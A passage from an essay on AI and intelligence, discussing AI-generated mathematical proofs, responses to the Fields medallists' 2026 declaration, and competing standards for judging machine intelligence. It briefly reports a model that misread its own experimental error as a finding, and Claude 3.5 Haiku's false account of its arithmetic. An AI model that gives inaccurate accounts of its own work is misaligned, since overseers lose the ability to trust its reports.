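Gowers notes that models can also prove difficult statements, and that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond a certain size is the sum of three primes. Formally, he showed that a suitable starting point exists, but nobody would say that he went looking for that number. The pattern may also have a more mundane explanation. People who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it, so they may leave counterexamples undiscovered.

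### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that AI companies treat these problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than people can absorb them, and without properly crediting earlier work.

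The declaration is mainly about what is good for mathematics, but it also contains a claim about evidence. The medallists write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights and interesting methods. It was a good sign because human mathematicians could hardly solve such a problem without first coming to understand something new, which they would then explain to others. Mitchell's doubts about GPT-4's bar exam score rest on the same kind of difference between people and models.

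The models may still have used insight to solve their problems. The medallists are worried about whether *people* will understand the results, and one can share that worry and still think that an intelligent process produced the proof. A correct proof has become a less reliable sign of insight, but it isn't evidence that insight was absent.

More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Gowers (2026) objects in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that it treats one mathematical temperament as the right one. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and others, including him, try to understand in order to solve problems. He agrees that people learn a lot from trying to solve a problem. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by studying the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8,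 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, which differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again at school.

Gowers also has a research group at Cambridge that tries to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it. He writes that language models can now prove such theorems without these insights, which has removed one of the group's main motivations. Wang's theorem prover had also managed without them, on a smaller scale. Language models, however, may have learned some human methods from what people have written.

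*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains further replies from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and M. Levent Doğan of LMU in Munich. Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. He adds that they already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. If enough computing power can solve celebrated problems, he would call that a discovery about the problems. Doğan thinks mathematicians are blaming machines for a standard they set themselves, since their universities and journals have rewarded people for output for decades.

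Nguyen's remark about the problems deserves more attention. People judged these problems to need exceptional ingenuity because the most capable people had failed to solve them, but that failure shows only that the problems were hard for people. They may be easier for a different kind of process, just as Gelernter's program easily treated one triangle as two. If so, a problem's difficulty for people is a poor measure of the intelligence of whatever solves it.

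Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, agrees with the medallists for a practical reason. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that even someone who only wants answers can't separate them from understanding, because people who lack the understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had said much the same about Kepler.

### Research without a proof checker

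In practice, current models also do worst at choosing the question and judging the answer. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, using the standard it would apply to an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met this standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

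In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. In an earlier round of the same tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. A person who understood the purpose of the experiment should have suspected the limit first.

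Other studies support this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which about 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories did rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

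None of this diminishes the proofs, and the comparison is not quite fair, because the Navier–Stokes agents ran on a stronger model than the public models Epoch tested. Still, it suggests that the proofs are possible because the agents start with a precise question that people have already judged worth asking, and can use a proof checker to find out whether they have answered it. Epoch's tasks offer neither. A model that is excellent at searching for something it can check may be much worse at noticing that it has set up the wrong search. People differ in this way too, but a person who could settle a 90-year-old problem would probably not mistake a setting for a discovery.

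### Trusting a result that nobody can follow

It is reasonable to believe the Navier–Stokes theorem even though very few people will ever understand the proof in detail and nobody will read everything the agents wrote. *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a paper on computer simulations by Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek, explains why such beliefs can be reasonable. A climate simulation, for example, may involve so many steps that nobody could follow all the ones that matter to its result. Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing the result if it comes from a *reliable* process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism*.

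They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Its developers may have tested the program against its specification and against measurements. Its results may stay the same when researchers change details of the model that shouldn't matter. Similar methods may have a history of success. Experts may have used their knowledge to build the simulation and judge its results. None of these requires anyone to follow the steps of a particular run.

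On this view, it is hard to decide which cases a good record covers. Someone who trusted the pneumonia program because of its record would have been justified at one hospital but mistaken at another. The problem is much smaller for proof checkers, because the kernel applies the same rules whatever the proof is about.

Confidence in a machine-checked proof depends almost entirely on the checker rather than on the program that wrote the proof. Suppose that only one in a million of a program's proofs is correct, and that a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a billion faulty ones. Out of a million proofs, the checker will accept, on average, one correct proof and 0.001 faulty ones. A proof that passes therefore has about a 99.9% chance of being correct.

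Someone can also deserve credit for intelligent thinking when their result cannot yet be trusted. In 1993, Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a colleague checking the manuscript found a serious gap. Wiles repaired it the following year with Richard Taylor's help. Nobody should have relied on the theorem in the meantime, but the gap was no reason to doubt that Wiles had been thinking.

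## Which kinds of processing count as intelligent

We can say that Wiles was thinking when he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem without defining intelligence. It is harder to judge whether a machine is thinking, even when we know every step it takes, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several standards for making that judgment.

Four very different processes help compare these standards. Levesque's Book B adds by looking up pairs of digits and carrying. Wang's theorem prover removes one logical connective at a time. The language model Llama3-8B adds using many partial rules about ranges and last digits. About 10,000 agents searched for and found the Navier–Stokes proof.

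### Sensible behaviour

The most generous standard depends only on what a system does and would do. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who imagined a robot that behaves in all the ways essential to speaking a language. Dummett held that we could credit the robot with implicitly knowing the language's theory of meaning "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if its mechanism were entirely different from ours. Dennett's view is similar, but he favours the condition about exponential search that he suggested to Block, so he doesn't think behaviour alone is enough.

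In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their main argument, which is that we credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way. This treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence, which is a weaker claim than defining intelligence as behaviour. They also require the behaviour to be broad, since they deny that a pocket calculator has general intelligence.

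### Rich processing

Block's own standard is "richness" of processing, which he guessed might involve applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. He wasn't sure that richness would be enough, and gave the example of a robot that looks and acts like you but is operated by a very small person inside it. This person speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot to name its favourite philosopher, the person works out from the manual that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it.

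The calculation is about as complicated as your own psychology, but the person doing it understands neither the question nor the answer. Block thought the robot might be simulating your thoughts without thinking them. Unlike Searle, he didn't conclude that manipulating symbols can never be enough for thinking. He suggested in a note that, for such a robot to think, the causes and effects inside it would have to mirror those among our mental states, but he didn't defend this condition.

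### Efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that a developer can give a system any level of skill at a known task by building in the solution or supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of situations from a video game with a good move for each, then respond to a new situation with the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

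Chollet's measure therefore takes account of what the system started with. Without its weights and averages, it is roughly

difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

where the difficulty depends on how far a task goes beyond what the system already had. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after 10 examples and the other after 10,000, the first is more intelligent.

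*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Chen and colleagues object more strongly. In a passage quoted on Daily Nous, they write that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is just as good a player as one who took one year. This is true, but Chollet would agree, since he denies that equal skill shows equal intelligence.

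### Search that depends on the problem

Nwadike and colleagues' account of reasoning gives another standard, although they don't equate reasoning with intelligence. For them, reasoning is a search that has to choose its steps as it goes and stop when a result meets a condition set by the problem. They trace the idea to John Locke, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it searches for other ideas to connect them.

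They distinguish reasoning from memorisation, which reproduces a text almost exactly, and from what they call comprehension, which relies on learned associations. One of their examples of comprehension is a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. A model can pick "populated areas" because the words go together, without working through any steps.

### A model of the subject

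Many researchers think that understanding requires an internal model of how things work. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) write that people understand through concepts that include knowledge of causes, which let them predict, explain and imagine what would happen if something were different. Such models are also compact. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is the progress from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, a short causal law that accounts for planetary motion.

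In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers, 51% agreed that a language model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial way, given enough data and computing power.

They also disagree about what having a model involves. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) quotes a demanding 1969 definition by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, under which an intelligent entity must have an adequate model of the world, including mathematics and its own goals, and answer a wide variety of questions using that model. Chen and colleagues require only that a system can say what would happen if circumstances were different. Nwadike and colleagues don't require a world model for reasoning, because mathematics and logic puzzles have explicit rules that a system can follow without one.

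### Five standards and four cases

Most of these authors did not discuss the four cases, so the verdicts here come from applying their standards as literally as possible:

| Standard | Book B | Wang's prover | Llama3-8B's addition | The agents' proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, sensible behaviour | No | No | Not from sums alone | Probably, given what else the agents can do |
| Rich processing | No | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
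| Efficient learning | No | No | Some learning, from a vast amount of text | Impossible to tell from the proof |
| Search that depends on the problem | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model of the subject | Only in the weak sense | In a limited sense | Doubtful | Unknown |

Wang's prover and Llama3-8B swap results between the third and fourth rows. Wang's program never learned anything, because Wang wrote all its rules. Chollet says that such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. But each step of the program depends on the line before it, and it stops when the lines show whether the statement is true. It therefore reasons by Nwadike and colleagues' definition, even though it never has to choose between promising ideas.

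Llama3-8B learned its rules, but it computes 226 − 68 in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can't add steps. This counts as comprehension at best. Nwadike and colleagues say the same about grokking, the delayed improvement on new problems that Nanda's group studied in their adding network. By this standard, a network that adds by rotation isn't reasoning either, however exact and general its method.

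Book B fails because it takes the same number of look-ups whatever the numbers are. It also earns no credit under Chollet's standard, but the person using it may deserve some. Someone who couldn't add yesterday but can add any list today after reading one pamphlet has learned a general skill from very little experience.

The agents do well on most of the standards, but their proof doesn't settle two. Chollet's measure would need an estimate of how far the proof went beyond what the models had already learned from an enormous amount of mathematics. The proof also describes how a vortex stretches and speeds up, but it doesn't show whether the models represented the fluid that way while working.

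The last row depends on which version of the standard we use. Anyone can rerun Book B to find what the total would be if one number were larger, so the book passes Chen and colleagues' test for the narrow subject of addition, as a calculator would. Wang's prover does a little more, because it finds a situation in which a false claim fails. Neither can explain its subject or use what it contains to understand another one, both of which Mitchell and Krakauer expect of a person. For systems like Llama3-8B, Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether enough correlations could amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, and whether "shortcut" would then still be the right word.

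Much of the disagreement in the table arises because the standards apply to different things. Dummett's standard applies to a whole system, the one from Nwadike and colleagues applies to the system's work on one problem, and Chollet's applies to how the system acquired its skills. We can therefore say without contradiction that Llama3-8B learned to add but doesn't reason when it adds. Dummett and Block do conflict, however, because Block's machine meets Dummett's standard but Block says it has no intelligence.

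### Does the standard keep rising?

Defenders of AI complain that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Chollet quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that each time someone got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said, "that's not thinking". Part of the reason, as Weizenbaum said, is that a program stops seeming intelligent once someone explains it. Turing made much the same point in 1948, in a passage Rapaport quotes.

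Chollet has the best reply. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays well, we can infer that they have a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a program that reached the same skill in another way. In 1973, Newell wrote that chess was known to involve planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, which was true of human players. IBM's Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without most of these abilities when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics who then stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence were still looking for the same abilities, but had learned that chess was a poor way to detect them.

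This defends critics who can say what the old test was supposed to measure and how the machine passed without having it, but not those who add a requirement only after a machine has met the last one. The fairest way to tell them apart is to have critics write down their requirements in advance. Chollet did this in 2019, when he said that evidence of stronger generalisation would have to take account of a system's built-in knowledge and training, and that winning more games would not be enough.

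Rapaport's January 2026 list of 18 features that an intelligent system might need shows how quickly such requirements can become outdated. One feature was making plans for itself to carry out, which he saw no evidence that language models could do. By September, agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, and it is hard to see how they could have done so without planning their own work. Rapaport had warned that models might already be able to do some of the things on his list. Crossing off an item when a machine achieves it leaves fewer requirements to meet, so it does not raise the standard.

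### People also use shortcuts

A strict standard might exclude people as well. People remember that 8 × 7 is 56 without working it out, and they use rules of thumb that fail when a problem changes. Chollet gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of points on a page. With only a few points, people quickly come close to the best answer, apparently by eye. When asked for the *longest* route instead, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining point. An examiner who saw a language model fail like this would probably say it had been using a shortcut.

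People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too. Rapaport mentions split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Some of them invent plausible explanations for odd things they have done, and Rapaport suggests that all our explanations of our own behaviour might be rationalisations like these. Chen and colleagues point out that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently.

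The objection succeeds against any standard that requires every answer to come from reasoning. The best reply is to apply the standard to what people can do when they can't rely on memory or habit. A person who remembers 8 × 7 can also work it out by adding eights, and a person who fails at longest routes can be taught a better method. People pass this test despite their shortcuts, but we then have to allow machines shortcuts too. Finding one shortcut in a model doesn't show that it can do nothing better. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a reason not to rely on such accounts as evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks intelligence.

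A second reply is that we can hold people and machines to the same standard and still need different amounts of evidence. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares the problem to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making objects that look like fruit. Similarly, he argues, knowing that a human brain produced an answer is relevant evidence, and using it is not prejudice against machines.

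Maudlin is right about this, but he goes further and says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His fruit comparison is a reason to examine the models more closely, but it doesn't establish whether they are intelligent.

### What *Beyond Behavior* gets right and wrong

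Konigsberg argues in *Beyond Behavior* that AI researchers have hardly looked into this question because they inherited Turing's decision to treat behaviour as sufficient evidence. He compares them with the behaviourists who dominated psychology from about 1913 to the late 1950s, who recorded what people did but refused to explain it by internal processes. That period ended when psychologists began to test theories about those processes, and he thinks AI needs a similar change.

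One of his examples is a 1971 experiment in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings of block structures and asked whether both showed the same object. Response times, which a record of right and wrong answers would leave out, rose by about one second for every 60 degrees between the two positions, as if people were turning one object in their minds at a steady speed.

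Konigsberg's main point about benchmarks is sound. A score of 86% on a test describes GPT-4's performance, but the score alone can't establish that GPT-4 understands language, even if the test is called a test of understanding. He also has a good answer to engineers who care only whether a system works. Once conditions change, they need to know how it works to predict whether it will keep working, as the hospitals that tried the pneumonia program found.

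His diagnosis is less convincing. The times that Shepard and Metzler measured are behaviour, and so are the answers to altered maths problems, which Konigsberg describes as going beyond the behavioural framework. Both tests add a comparison chosen so that different processes would give different results. Pfungst made such a comparison with Clever Hans in the 1900s, observing only the horse's behaviour. The fault in many benchmarks may therefore be that they record too little behaviour under too few conditions.

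AI researchers asked about process from the start, even if many later benchmarks ignored it. Newell, Shaw and Simon studied how hints and earlier results affected the Logic Theorist, and Newell and Simon went on to compare their next program step by step with a student thinking aloud. This history also doesn't fit very well with Konigsberg's claim that researchers judged the Logic Theorist strictly by which theorems it could prove. Konigsberg himself names Newell and Simon among the people who brought internal processes back into psychology.

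He also proposes a test to separate reasoning from memorising. Some problems would have a familiar structure and new content, and others a new structure and familiar content. He expects a reasoner to find the first kind easy and the second hard, and a memoriser to do the opposite. But a model that has learned a routine would also find the first kind easy, as many models did when Mirzadeh's group changed the names and numbers in school maths problems. And it isn't clear why a memoriser should do well on problems whose structure it has never seen.

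Even with better evidence about how a system produces its answers, researchers would still have to decide which kinds of processing count as intelligent. Konigsberg wants them to ask whether the process behind an answer "warrants the attribution" of intelligence, but he only briefly describes a process that would. He writes that genuine compositional reasoning means breaking a problem into parts, applying specific principles to each and combining the results, which both Book B and a pocket calculator do.
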